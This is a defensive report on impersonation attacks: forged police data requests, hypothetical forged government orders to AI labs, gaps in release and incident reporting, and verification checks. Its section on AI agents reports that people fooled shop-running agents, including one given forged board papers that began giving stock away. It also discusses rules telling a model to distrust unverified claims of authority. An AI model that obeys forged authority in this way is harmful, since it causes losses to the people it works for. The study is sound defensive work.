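Bloomberg then reported that Apple and Meta had also complied with forged requests, according to Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022). Three people familiar with the matter said that Google, Snap and Twitter had complied too, according to BusinessWorld's *Tech giants duped into giving up clients’ personal data*. *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access* (Miller-Osborn, 2026) reports that Apple and Meta gave out basic subscriber details such as home addresses, phone numbers and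 internet addresses. Law enforcement officials and industry investigators cited in the BusinessWorld article said the forgers had used the data to target women and minors, and had pressured some of them into making sexual images.

In April 2021 a British teenager using the name Everlynn advertised false police requests aimed at companies including Apple, Snapchat and Google for $100 to $250 each. A month earlier the same seller had offered an Argentine government email account for $150. Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Krebs on Security that the fraud was "not a matter of skill". He thought it wasn't more common because most criminal hackers considered it too risky.

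### Why a genuine address was enough

Discord's check confirmed, as designed, that the message came from a police account, but the company needed to know whether a police officer had written it. The reviewer had probably never met the officer and had no voice or writing style to compare, so the forgers did not have to imitate either.

Companies could not easily look up the officer either. The United States has about 18,000 police organisations, and there are tens of thousands worldwide. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, said there was no reliable master list of people entitled to make these demands, and that one would change constantly. He called the system "only as secure as the least secure individual police officer email account".

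A phone call to the police department would probably have exposed the Discord forgery, because hackers who control an officer's mailbox don't usually control the station's telephone. But a small department may not answer at night, and the forgers had claimed that every minute mattered. The reviewer would also need a reliable source for the phone number. One hacker told Krebs on Security that some forgers got into police email by first hacking the agency's website, where a reviewer would naturally look for the number.

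Refusing was also morally risky, because delaying a real request could lead to someone's death. Complying with a forged request would leak a customer's record, and the company might never find out. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, told Bloomberg that police use emergency requests in life-threatening emergencies every day, so a company that refused all of them would eventually contribute to a death. A reviewer who wasn't sure had good reason to send the data, and the forgers took advantage of that.

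### Portals, callbacks and signatures

According to Android Authority, Stamos recommended in 2022 that companies confirm requests by calling back and push police to use dedicated online portals, where companies can more easily notice a hijacked account.

A portal lets a company check an agency when the agency registers, rather than during an emergency. Google runs its own, the Law Enforcement Request System. Kodex Global runs one that police and companies use to manage subpoenas, warrants and emergency requests.

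The weak point then becomes registration. *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* (Paganini, 2025) reported that Google confirmed in September 2025 that hackers had created a false account on its portal, and said it had shut the account down. The hackers got no user data, according to TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal*. That is a much better result than in 2022, but Google confirmed the false account after a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters had boasted about its access on the messaging app Telegram. Hackers who wanted data would have had more reason to keep quiet.

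Hackers can also take over a police officer's existing portal account. Miller-Osborn found that a seller on a criminal forum offered access to Kodex Global for $2,000 and US police email accounts for $1,000 each in February 2026. The prices are several times what Everlynn charged in 2021. This is weak evidence that better protection has made accounts scarcer, because an American police account is probably worth more than an Argentine one and the seller may have had nothing to sell. Miller-Osborn works for Dataminr, which sells monitoring of such forums, but her main advice, to confirm every emergency request by calling the department's publicly listed number, doesn't require its products.

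In July 2021 a bipartisan group of US senators introduced the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act, which called for federal, state and tribal courts to put digital signatures on orders authorising surveillance, seizing website domains or removing online content. The senators said that forgers had copied judges' signatures to authorise illegal wiretaps and to take down genuine reviews and websites. Digital signatures would stop forgers who have only an image of a judge's signature, but would do little to stop forged emergency requests, because courts don't issue those.

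### Has it worked?

The FBI was still concerned in November 2024, when it sent companies a notice, *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests*. As of August, it had seen more posts about forged requests on criminal forums, and it said that these posts and the sale of stolen logins had led to more such requests. It didn't say how many were made or how many succeeded. Some posts were plainly sales talk, such as one from a criminal who claimed to "own" government email accounts in more than 25 countries.

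The notice includes one clear failure, a forged request that PayPal refused. A criminal posted pictures of it in March 2024. The request purported to concern a child trafficking investigation and to be made under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets one country's authorities formally ask another's for evidence. It included a case number and a legal code. The FBI doesn't explain how PayPal recognized the forgery.

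The FBI advised reviewers to look for altered signatures and logos, and to check that the laws cited are ones the supposed sender would use. A foreign police force, for instance, has no reason to cite American statutes. These checks catch careless forgers but are less useful against someone with a genuine document to copy, and one seller in the FBI's notice was offering stolen subpoenas. The FBI also recommended contacting "the sender and originating authority" about a suspicious request. Contacting the authority is the useful step, because an email to the sender of a forged request goes to the forger.

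Two months after the notice, hackers allegedly used the federal courts in the same way. US prosecutors charged a British teenager, Thalha Jubair, in September 2025 over attacks by a group known as Scattered Spider. According to Fortune (2025), he allegedly contacted the court network's help desk on 8 January 2025 and tricked a representative into resetting a password. The group took over other accounts, including one belonging to a federal magistrate judge, and searched the judge's email for "subpoena" and "scattered spider". The hackers then used one of the accounts to send a financial company an emergency request for customer information, according to *US government charges British teenager*.

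If these allegations are accurate, the hackers first deceived the courts' help desk, which gave them a genuine court address to use on the financial company. A careful reviewer might still have wondered why a court was asking, because courts usually rule on investigators' requests rather than make their own. Krebs on Security (2025) has linked Jubair to the Everlynn name, which suggests that arrests and publicity had done little to close the market.

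These cases don't show whether forged requests now succeed less often, because a company that refuses a forgery has little reason to announce it and one that is deceived may not know. Portals and callbacks probably help where companies use them consistently, but an attacker can still look for a company that doesn't.

### A false order to an AI company

Nobody has publicly reported a forged government order to an AI company, so what follows is inference, using a recent genuine order for comparison.

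On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against use in hacking. Amazon researchers found what they considered a way around the safeguards, and Amazon told the government. At 1 p.m. on 12 June officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of an unspecified "national security threat", according to a company source cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the models and also gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), and by 10 p.m. it had cut everybody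 off.

An employee trained to spot fraud would have found much of this suspicious. The call came without warning, set a very short deadline and gave no explanation, and the letter threatened penalties. The FBI's advice to compare a demand with what the sender would normally write would not have helped, because the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", so even a lawyer could have mistaken the real order for a forgery.

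AI companies have advantages that Discord lacked. Only a few federal offices could plausibly send such an order, so a lab can keep a list of their names and numbers. Rasch thought no such list was possible for police forces. The Commerce Department issued the letter, and Anthropic already had a testing partnership with a centre there. Anthropic also had more time than an emergency data request allows. The models stayed up for more than seven hours after the 2:30 p.m. deadline while chief executive Amodei and others argued with officials. They seem to have disagreed with the order, and no report suggests that they doubted it was real. But a forged letter would probably be exposed during several hours of talks with the department that supposedly sent it.

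Anthropic acted only once it had the letter, so a phone call alone, real or forged, would probably not have been enough.

Knowing which officials may give orders is harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been leading the government's response to Mythos, but the letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). According to a later Axios account, the White House sent it. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating who could use the newest models, while a White House official said it did not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). An employee who got a call from an unfamiliar official could confirm that the person worked at the White House and still not know whether to obey.

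A forgery's success would also depend on what it ordered. A false order to withdraw a model has a precedent in the forged court orders that took down websites. Customers would notice within minutes, the government would deny issuing it, and the company could restore the model, so the harm would probably last hours. A company would badly want to believe a false order lifting a restriction. But the real order lifting restrictions came after Anthropic had agreed to conditions, according to DW, and the people who negotiated those conditions would have been expecting it.

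A forged demand for a model's weights would be the most dangerous, because a company can't take back a copy, just as Discord couldn't take back a customer's data. But lawyers would almost certainly examine such an unusual demand first. Someone posing as a government tester might get early access more easily, since labs already give real testers access before a release.

Requests about a single customer look most like emergency data requests. Before the June order, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that later in June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved. An impostor who could add a name to such a list would get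 a powerful model for whoever was behind that name, and one who could remove a name might leave a company unable to find flaws in its own software. Little of the harm from either mistake would fall on the lab, and outsiders who might question the decision would not see it, as they would if a public model were withdrawn.

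## Release decisions, incident reports and rulemaking as targets

No publicly known impersonation has changed the wording of an AI rule, the response to an AI incident or a model release, even by adding one name to a list of approved customers. In the nearest known cases, hackers tried to get into policy experts' mailboxes, and two comedians heard what OpenAI's staff thought about military AI. How easily an impostor could go further depends on procedures that companies and governments publish in some detail.

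### Who approves a release

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report, which other employees and usually outside specialists critique. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. They must promptly share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. The current version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on 2 December.

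At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The advisory group reviews one written report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards before recommending whether the model is safe enough to release. The board committee can also delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before that year's AI summit in Paris. These documents date from 2025, but OpenAI (2026) said in a new framework on its legal duties, published in May, that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation.

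The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar structure. When a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. A corporate governance body must find it adequate before the model's general release.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Report every three to six months |
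| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership; a board committee can delay | Reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | Safety case at set thresholds |

An impostor would struggle to deceive everyone in any of these chains. Dozens of people spend weeks testing a model and arguing about the results, and a forged email from one of them would contradict what the others know. The weak point comes afterwards, when someone tells the engineers who operate the service that the decision has been made. None of the three published frameworks sets out how those engineers should confirm the decision. The companies may well have internal rules for this, since most large software companies restrict who can change a live product.

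A written record helps only if people expect to see it. OpenAI has said it publishes its safety findings with each major release, so an engineer there could reasonably ask why if a release came without them. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but an engineer would have no reason to worry if a smaller release had no new Risk Report.

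Anthropic's other rules would probably expose a false approval, though perhaps only after the release. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and the board and the trust hear about decisions directly from the people who made them. A general release is also public, so the real chief executive would find out within minutes and could withdraw the model unless the company had published its weights.

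### False reasons to stop or to hurry

False orders to stop a release may be more likely to succeed than false orders to proceed. Release procedures are meant to prevent the launch of a dangerous model, so they require several people's consent to proceed and much less to halt. OpenAI's board committee can delay a launch without anyone else's agreement. If staff received an email in the chair's name ordering a delay the night before a launch, they would have good reasons to comply, because waiting looks responsible and a one-day delay usually does little harm. The deception would probably last until someone asked the chair what she wanted tested, which staff would have to do anyway.

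Companies are right to require less proof for a halt than for a launch. Requiring equal proof would make them slower to stop a dangerous model, which is a much worse mistake than losing a day to an unnecessary halt.

An impostor could also try to change the evidence that decision-makers rely on. An appendix to Anthropic's policy covers the case where the company has developed a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and release until it had a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, but only while it believed it still had a significant lead. A message from someone posing as a rival lab's employee, warning that the rival was weeks from an equivalent model, would therefore be directly relevant to whether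 Anthropic continued the delay.

This message is unusually hard to check. Anthropic can phone its own board members, but it can't expect a rival to confirm a secret project. It acknowledges that it will often not know enough to tell whether such a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Its executives would presumably want more than one anonymous tip, but an impostor could send several under different names.

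In the same policy, Anthropic says it thinks every developer of models at this level will probably need controls that stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the company's rules on how its models may be used. The controls are meant for insiders who abuse their position, but they would also limit what someone impersonating the CEO could do. Anthropic recommends them for the whole industry and does not promise to adopt them on its own.

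Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. During the pause, an employee ordered to release such a model would have an obvious reason to question the order, because it would contradict a public announcement by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The pause could also make a false announcement more damaging, because customers and investors are waiting to hear when it ends, as traders were waiting for the bitcoin decision in 2024.

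### Outsiders with a reason to ask

Companies are giving more outsiders a part in these decisions, which improves oversight but also creates new roles for an impostor to claim. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord asks companies for four layers of control: controls on the models themselves, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members who receive reports from the rest.

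The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December, according to Stan (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first board committee reviews by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

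These dates leave the companies a few weeks to bring in auditors whom most of their employees have never met. Auditors ask searching questions about safety controls and expect complete answers, so an impostor would need little pretext. Someone who called a member of the safety team in early January, said he worked for the new auditor and asked for the latest test results would sound like a real auditor. He would have little need to impersonate a particular person, since the staff wouldn't know the auditors' names.

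In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent testers who get access similar to an employee's. They would be harder to impersonate than visiting auditors, because employees come to know them and they presumably have company accounts. But their level of access would also make those accounts more useful to an attacker who took one over.

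Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports receive a version with almost nothing removed. The company commits to an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. It must send the reviewers their copy within a week of submitting the report to the board and the trust, and someone posing as a reviewer could ask for one during that week. The company has a good defence because it chooses the reviewers itself, with the trust's approval, and can check any request against a short list.

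Government testers also have a plausible reason to call AI companies. On 5 May 2026 the Trump administration announced voluntary agreements that give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre access to several companies' models before release, and an executive order in June formalised the opportunity for such reviews, according to the accounting and consulting firm EY. Officials on the task force that negotiated the auditing deadlines have a plausible reason to call too. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and its vice chairs come from other parts of the government.

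The White House announced the deadlines in a statement on an X account it runs, Stan reports. Company representatives had been at the meeting, so they could tell the statement was genuine, but lower-level employees had only news reports and the post to judge by.

### Who hears about an incident, and how fast

People often send incident reports in a hurry, to recipients they may never have dealt with. California, New York and the European Union all require AI developers to report serious incidents, but their deadlines differ widely.

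| Rule | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| The same act, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | The state | 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
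| The White House accord | The company's own board committee | None |

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The executive order that Trump signed with the accord directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and has nothing to do with incidents. An employee who hasn't followed the news might see the unfamiliar term in a genuine government letter and take it for a forger's mistake, although a forger who has followed the news would use it too.

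None of these deadlines comes with a rule on how the company and the agency should verify each other's identity. The laws mostly leave the method of reporting to the agencies, which can require companies to register or log in. Agencies have some incentive to do so, because false reports waste their time, but less incentive to prove to a company that a follow-up call really comes from them.

An impostor has a better chance during the follow-up to an incident report, when the company expects questions and may not know which official will ask them. An impostor can use public disclosures to time the call. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all announced that their models got into outside computer systems during tests, and for several weeks after each announcement a call from a supposed investigator would have seemed normal. The caller could have learned details left out of the announcement, such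 as how the model got through and whether the gap was closed.

California also lets members of the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. This is useful because a user or an independent researcher may be the first to notice a problem, but it also means that anybody can file a report in a well-known researcher's name. The state would normally have to ask the company about the report, so the company would get a genuine official enquiry about an invented incident. Calling the office back would confirm the enquiry, just as contacting Christine Lagarde's staff confirmed that she had talked to "Zelensky". The company could only answer by investigating the claim.

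False reports could in principle reach other governments. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China. An outsider would find it very hard to get onto such a line. A more realistic danger is that an official believes a false report and passes it on, and the other side gives it more weight because it came over the hotline.

### A false alarm on a Friday night

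Suppose an AI lab released a new model on Tuesday. At 11:40 p.m. on Friday, the engineer on duty gets a message from someone using the name of a real tester at an outside evaluation company. The sender warns that a simple technique defeats the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and that people are already sharing it online. The sender asks the lab to go back to the previous model within the hour and gives a mobile number for questions. The details are invented, but the choices the engineer faces are realistic.

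If the engineer obeys at 11:50 p.m., the old model is running by 12:10 a.m. At 9 a.m. on Saturday the evaluation company replies that its tester sent nothing, and by 9:30 the new model is running again. For nine hours and twenty minutes, customers have used a different model from the one their software was set up to use, and some of their products have malfunctioned.

The sender may also have wanted the rollback. New versions often fix weaknesses in old ones, so someone who knows how to abuse the old model would benefit from its return. Security engineers call forcing a return to a weaker version a downgrade attack, and here the attacker would only need to sound worried about safety to attempt one.

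The engineer may decide that the message is probably a hoax and leave it until Monday. The delay does no harm if it is a hoax. But if the tester is real, the flaw stays open until 9 a.m. on Monday, more than 57 hours after the warning, and the lab would also have to explain why it ignored a correct report from its own evaluator.

The engineer's third option is to check. At 11:45 she calls the evaluation company's emergency number, which is listed in the contract, and nobody answers. At 11:50 she asks the sender for the exact test and wakes a colleague on the safety team, who tries it on the model. By 12:10 the colleague knows whether the model gives the dangerous answer. If the flaw is real, the rollback finishes at 12:30, 20 minutes later than if she had obeyed the sender.

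| Choice | If the message is false | If the message is true |
|---|---|---|
| Obey at once | Over nine hours on the wrong model | Flaw closed at 12:10 a.m. |
| Wait until Monday | No cost | Flaw open for over 57 hours |
| Check first | A colleague loses some sleep | Flaw closed at 12:30 a.m. |

Obeying at once is still the right choice if the flaw is dangerous enough. If the message is false, obeying it leaves the wrong model running for 28 times as long as the check would take. When half of all such messages are false, obeying at once is better only if the open flaw does more than 28 times as much harm per hour as the disruption. When one in ten is false, the flaw has to do only about three times as much harm. Even that is a lot for most flaws, since they have usually been open for days already. A flaw that lets people get help with a biological weapon may do that much harm, and the engineer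 has no time to work out whether it does.

She could avoid much of the problem by blocking questions on the affected subject while her colleague runs the test. The block would inconvenience a few biologists for 20 minutes if the message were false, and leave very little time to exploit the flaw if it were true.

Running the test also makes the sender's identity matter much less. If the model gives a dangerous answer, the flaw is real whether an evaluator, a hoaxer or a rival reported it. The lab should still choose the remedy itself, because someone who sends a true report can ask for the wrong fix. The engineer should also not tell the sender what the test found until they have reached the evaluation company by phone, since an impostor may be after that information.

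Anthropic already lets employees report suspected breaches of its scaling policy anonymously, and it promises to investigate promptly and to act on reports it substantiates. Investigators can't rely on an anonymous sender's reputation, so they have to look at the evidence, a step people are tempted to skip when a message appears to come from a famous evaluator.

The legal deadlines also leave time for the check. The shortest deadline in the rules above is 24 hours, and the check in this example takes less than an hour.

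Some reports can't be checked in 20 minutes. A report that a model sometimes deceives its users over a long task, or that a spy has copied its weights, might take weeks to investigate. The identity and record of the person reporting would matter much more in those cases, so a careful impostor would make a report of this kind.

### Comments in other people's names

Before an American agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Anyone can comment, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2019 that the law does not require agencies to verify commenters' identities.

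The best-known abuse of this process came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. About 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal that broadband companies had paid for. Marketing firms hired to recruit supporters had mostly attached real people's names and addresses to comments without their consent. A 19-year-old college student filed another 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

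Only the paid campaign impersonated anyone, but both sets of comments were meant to make an opinion look popular. Neither probably changed the outcome. The commission's chair had announced his plan to repeal the rules before the comment period opened, the commission voted for repeal that December, and an agency is supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than count the comments like votes.

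This suggests that mass forgery is a poor way to influence an AI rule, although it can hide genuine public opinion from officials. A single forged technical comment could have more influence. Few people can explain in detail how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so agency staff writing a rule on the subject would closely read a long comment from a respected safety researcher. If an impostor filed one in such a researcher's name, arguing that a certain test was unreliable, it could influence the staff even if nobody else read it.

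Public dockets provide some protection, because an impersonated researcher can see the comment and disown it. But researchers rarely search dockets for their own names, and the agency may not ask them whether a comment is theirs. Legislation is more exposed because congressional staff gather advice through unpublished emails and calls, often while several versions of a bill are circulating. In November, Amodei published what he called an early outline for AI legislation, with five principles ranging from risk assessments to limits on the pace of AI development. A fake email to a Senate aide offering Anthropic's draft wording for one of the principles would have looked like a natural next step.

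The aide would probably send the draft to people she knew at the company before using it, and other companies' lobbyists would examine the text too. A false draft would have to get past many readers to end up in a law. An impostor who only wanted to learn the committee's plans could stop after the aide's first reply.

### AI agents as the ones deceived

Some recipients of false orders are now AI systems. In Project Vend, Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its office, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers over chat. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that an employee had convinced the agent that he had been elected chief executive of the business. When The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters gave the agent forged documents showing a board decision, and it began giving its stock away.

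These were playful trials in which people were trying to fool the agents, and the losses were small. Both agents ran on older models than Anthropic's current ones. But the reporters' trick closely resembles the use of fake lawyers in the New York fraud case, because in both a second source seemed to confirm the order. An agent that takes instructions over chat has few of the advantages that saved some human targets. Unless someone has given it a way to check, it has no memory of the chief executive's manner to compare with the message and can't ask in person.

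In the constitution it uses to shape Claude's behaviour, Anthropic instructs Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. It also wants Claude to be more careful with messages that try to loosen its restrictions than with messages asking it to be more cautious. This is sensible for a chatbot, since a false request for caution usually leads only to an unhelpful answer. An agent that controlled which model customers received would need a stricter rule, because a false request for caution could make it bring back the older, weaker model that an attacker wanted.

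Instructions in a constitution, like staff training, make an agent less likely to be deceived but can't rule it out. A company can also limit what the agent can do. If the software that changes prices or releases models requires approval through a separate system, it doesn't matter much whether the agent believed the impostor. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This might catch an agent acting on a false order, but only after it had started, and only if the AI searching the logs correctly judged that the order was false.

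## Verification practices tested against the cases

Staff can check a request in several ways, and each check fails against a different kind of impostor. For example, a SIM swap can let an impostor answer calls to the real person's number, but it doesn't help them answer a question about last week's lunch.

### Calling back

The FBI tells anyone who hears from a supposed senior official to find a phone number for that person independently and call it. The call also defeats a faked caller ID, as it did in New Hampshire. A number from the message itself is unsafe because the impostor may answer it.

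A company should record phone numbers before anyone needs them, because someone searching in a hurry may find a number that hackers have planted on an official website. Some forgers of police requests could have planted numbers this way.

A callback can also reach the wrong person. After a SIM swap like the one used against the SEC, a call to the mobile number on file goes to the hijacker's phone. Keeping a second number, such as a desk line, reduces this risk. The person who answers may also be honest but mistaken, as European Central Bank staff were about the fake Zelensky. The caller should therefore ask for the person who supposedly made the request, or their office, rather than someone else who has dealt with them.

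### A question about a book

In July 2024 an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but the number and profile picture were unfamiliar. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, asked for discretion and said that Italy's market regulator and the Milan stock exchange already knew about it, according to Lepido's *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (2024).

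The executive then talked by phone with someone who had a convincing copy of Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said the deal required a currency transaction and was confidential, which was why he was using a different phone. The executive noticed that the caller's intonation was slightly mechanical and said, "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you." He asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

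Ferrari declined to comment, and the account of the call comes from unnamed people familiar with it. Bloomberg, which employs Lepido, saw the messages. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* gives much the same account but may rely on the same reporting. The story is credible, but the executive already had good reasons for doubt before he asked the question.

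The question worked because the recommendation was recent and did not appear in any interview. It might have failed if Vigna had sent the title over WhatsApp and the caller had been reading his messages, so a detail shared in person is safer. This kind of question also requires a shared past, so it would not help an engineer who gets a call from an auditor she has never met.

A small team could adopt the FBI's idea of a secret word, but the caller has to say it first. If an employee says it to an impostor to prove her own identity, the impostor can use it on her colleagues. In a company of thousands, the word would probably leak within weeks.

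### Logins and email addresses

Passkeys protect accounts from pages like the false Microsoft login that hackers showed to AI policy experts. A passkey consists of two keys that a phone, computer or hardware token creates for one website. The secret key stays with the user and the site keeps the public key. A login then goes as follows:

1. The site sends the browser a random number.
2. The browser passes the number to the user's device, along with the address of the site that is really open.
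3. The device looks for a key that it made for that address. On a lookalike site it finds none and signs nothing.
4. On the genuine site the device signs the number, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

The user never sees the secret key, so nobody can trick her into typing it into the wrong page. The FBI's advice never to send a login code to anyone by email, text or messaging app is sound, but it does not cover a code typed into a fake login page.

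The login volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025), revised in July 2025, does not count a code that the user types in as resistant to phishing. The revision also covers synced passkeys, according to NIST's *Let's Get Digital! Updated Digital Identity Guidelines Are Here*. A cloud account copies these passkeys between a person's devices, which is convenient, but a thief who takes over the account may be able to get the copies. The SEC case, in which login protection had been disabled, showed that convenience also matters for security.

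Passkeys don't help when the owner is already logged in and approves a malicious app, as Chris Coyier did. They also fail if a help desk will reset the account for anyone who tells a convincing story.

Email domain authentication stops strangers from sending mail as a company's real domain. The domain's owner publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail and a key for checking signatures, and can ask other mail systems to reject messages that fail these checks. An impersonator can still register a domain that differs by one letter and publish valid records for it. Mail from a hijacked account also passes because it comes from authorized servers.

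Most of the impostors whose addresses are publicly known used private, lookalike or hijacked accounts, which domain authentication would not have caught. Authentication may be part of the reason they used such accounts, since it can stop a forger from using the exact domain.

### Second approvers and signed announcements

With two-person approval, the second approver has to make her own phone call to verify the request. Software can require two logins before a payment or model release goes through, but it can't ensure that she makes the call.

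To sign an announcement, the publisher's software calculates a short fingerprint of the text and signs the fingerprint with the secret key, so the signature check fails if even a comma has changed. A lab has to keep the secret key off the computers that run its website and social media accounts, or one break-in could compromise the key too.

Few ordinary readers will check a signature, and a hijacker can post without one. Signatures would be more useful to news agencies, trading firms and large customers, whose software could check them automatically. Joint publication is easier for everyone else to check. If a lab and a regulator always announce a model recall together on their own websites, a hijacker needs to break into both. But either organisation can then delay a genuine warning, so the rule should let one of them publish an urgent notice alone and the other confirm it soon afterwards.

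### Detection software

The FBI advises people to look for distorted hands, wrong shadows and lag in a call, and to listen closely to tone and word choice. It also admits that voice clones can sound nearly identical to the real person. The listening experiments give little reason to rely on its advice to listen closely.

Software does better under test conditions. A detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their online game was right 94.5% of the time on the same kinds of clips. It scored about 84% on some of the newer speech generators, including those that build speech piece by piece, as a language model builds text. By late October 2026, 13 systems had scored above 95% on a benchmark from the company Podonos, according to a reference in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). That paper promotes a vendor's first place, which another company had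 held a month earlier.

Audio detectors have performed much worse outside the laboratory. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes a test on deepfakes that people had posted or submitted in 2024. On a standard measure of how well software ranks fakes above genuine recordings, audio detectors scored about 50% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Guessing scores 50% on this measure and perfect detection scores 100%, so a fall that large leaves a good detector close to guessing. Researchers have also done little work on live calls, where software has to judge speech as it arrives.

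*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) provides the most useful figures for phone calls because it tested detectors under more realistic conditions after training them on similar audio. With 1% of genuine speech wrongly flagged, one system caught 88.2% of fakes when the synthetic speech was fed directly into the call and 76.3% when it was played through a loudspeaker. These figures are more than a year old, and voice generators and detectors have both improved since, so current rates could be higher or lower.

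NIST's 2025 guidelines also added controls against forged media and injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds false images or sound directly into a system, bypassing the camera or microphone. These controls apply when someone proves their identity to an organisation, for example to open an account, so they do not protect an employee who gets an unexpected video call.

Detection software looks for synthetic speech, so it would miss a human mimic and flag a genuine speaker who uses a synthetic voice because of illness. A warning is a good reason to call back, but the lack of one doesn't justify skipping the callback.

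### The checks against the cases

The table shows whether each check would have worked if the person or business best placed to use it had used it properly. In the SEC case, for example, that was the phone shop, which could have called the number before moving it to a new SIM card. "Would" means that the check would have stopped the deception, or at least protected whoever used it. The table leaves out the Republican ad with the fake James Talarico because its makers had already labelled it.

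| Case | Callback | Private question | Passkey | Email domain check | Second approver | Signed or joint notice | Detection software | Reason for each "might" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails as Lynne Parker | Would | Might | Would | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Some targets may not have known Parker |
| Emails as John Moolenaar | Would | Might | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Many recipients may never have met him |
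| OpenAI's call with "Umerov" | Would | Might | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Might | Staff may have remembered nothing private; the voice may have been human |
| The Fed's call with "Zelensky" | Would | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Might | The voice may have been human |
| False Susie Wiles, 2025 | Would | Would | Might | Would not | Might | Would not | Might | Nobody has explained how the contacts leaked; approval covers only payments; some people got only texts |
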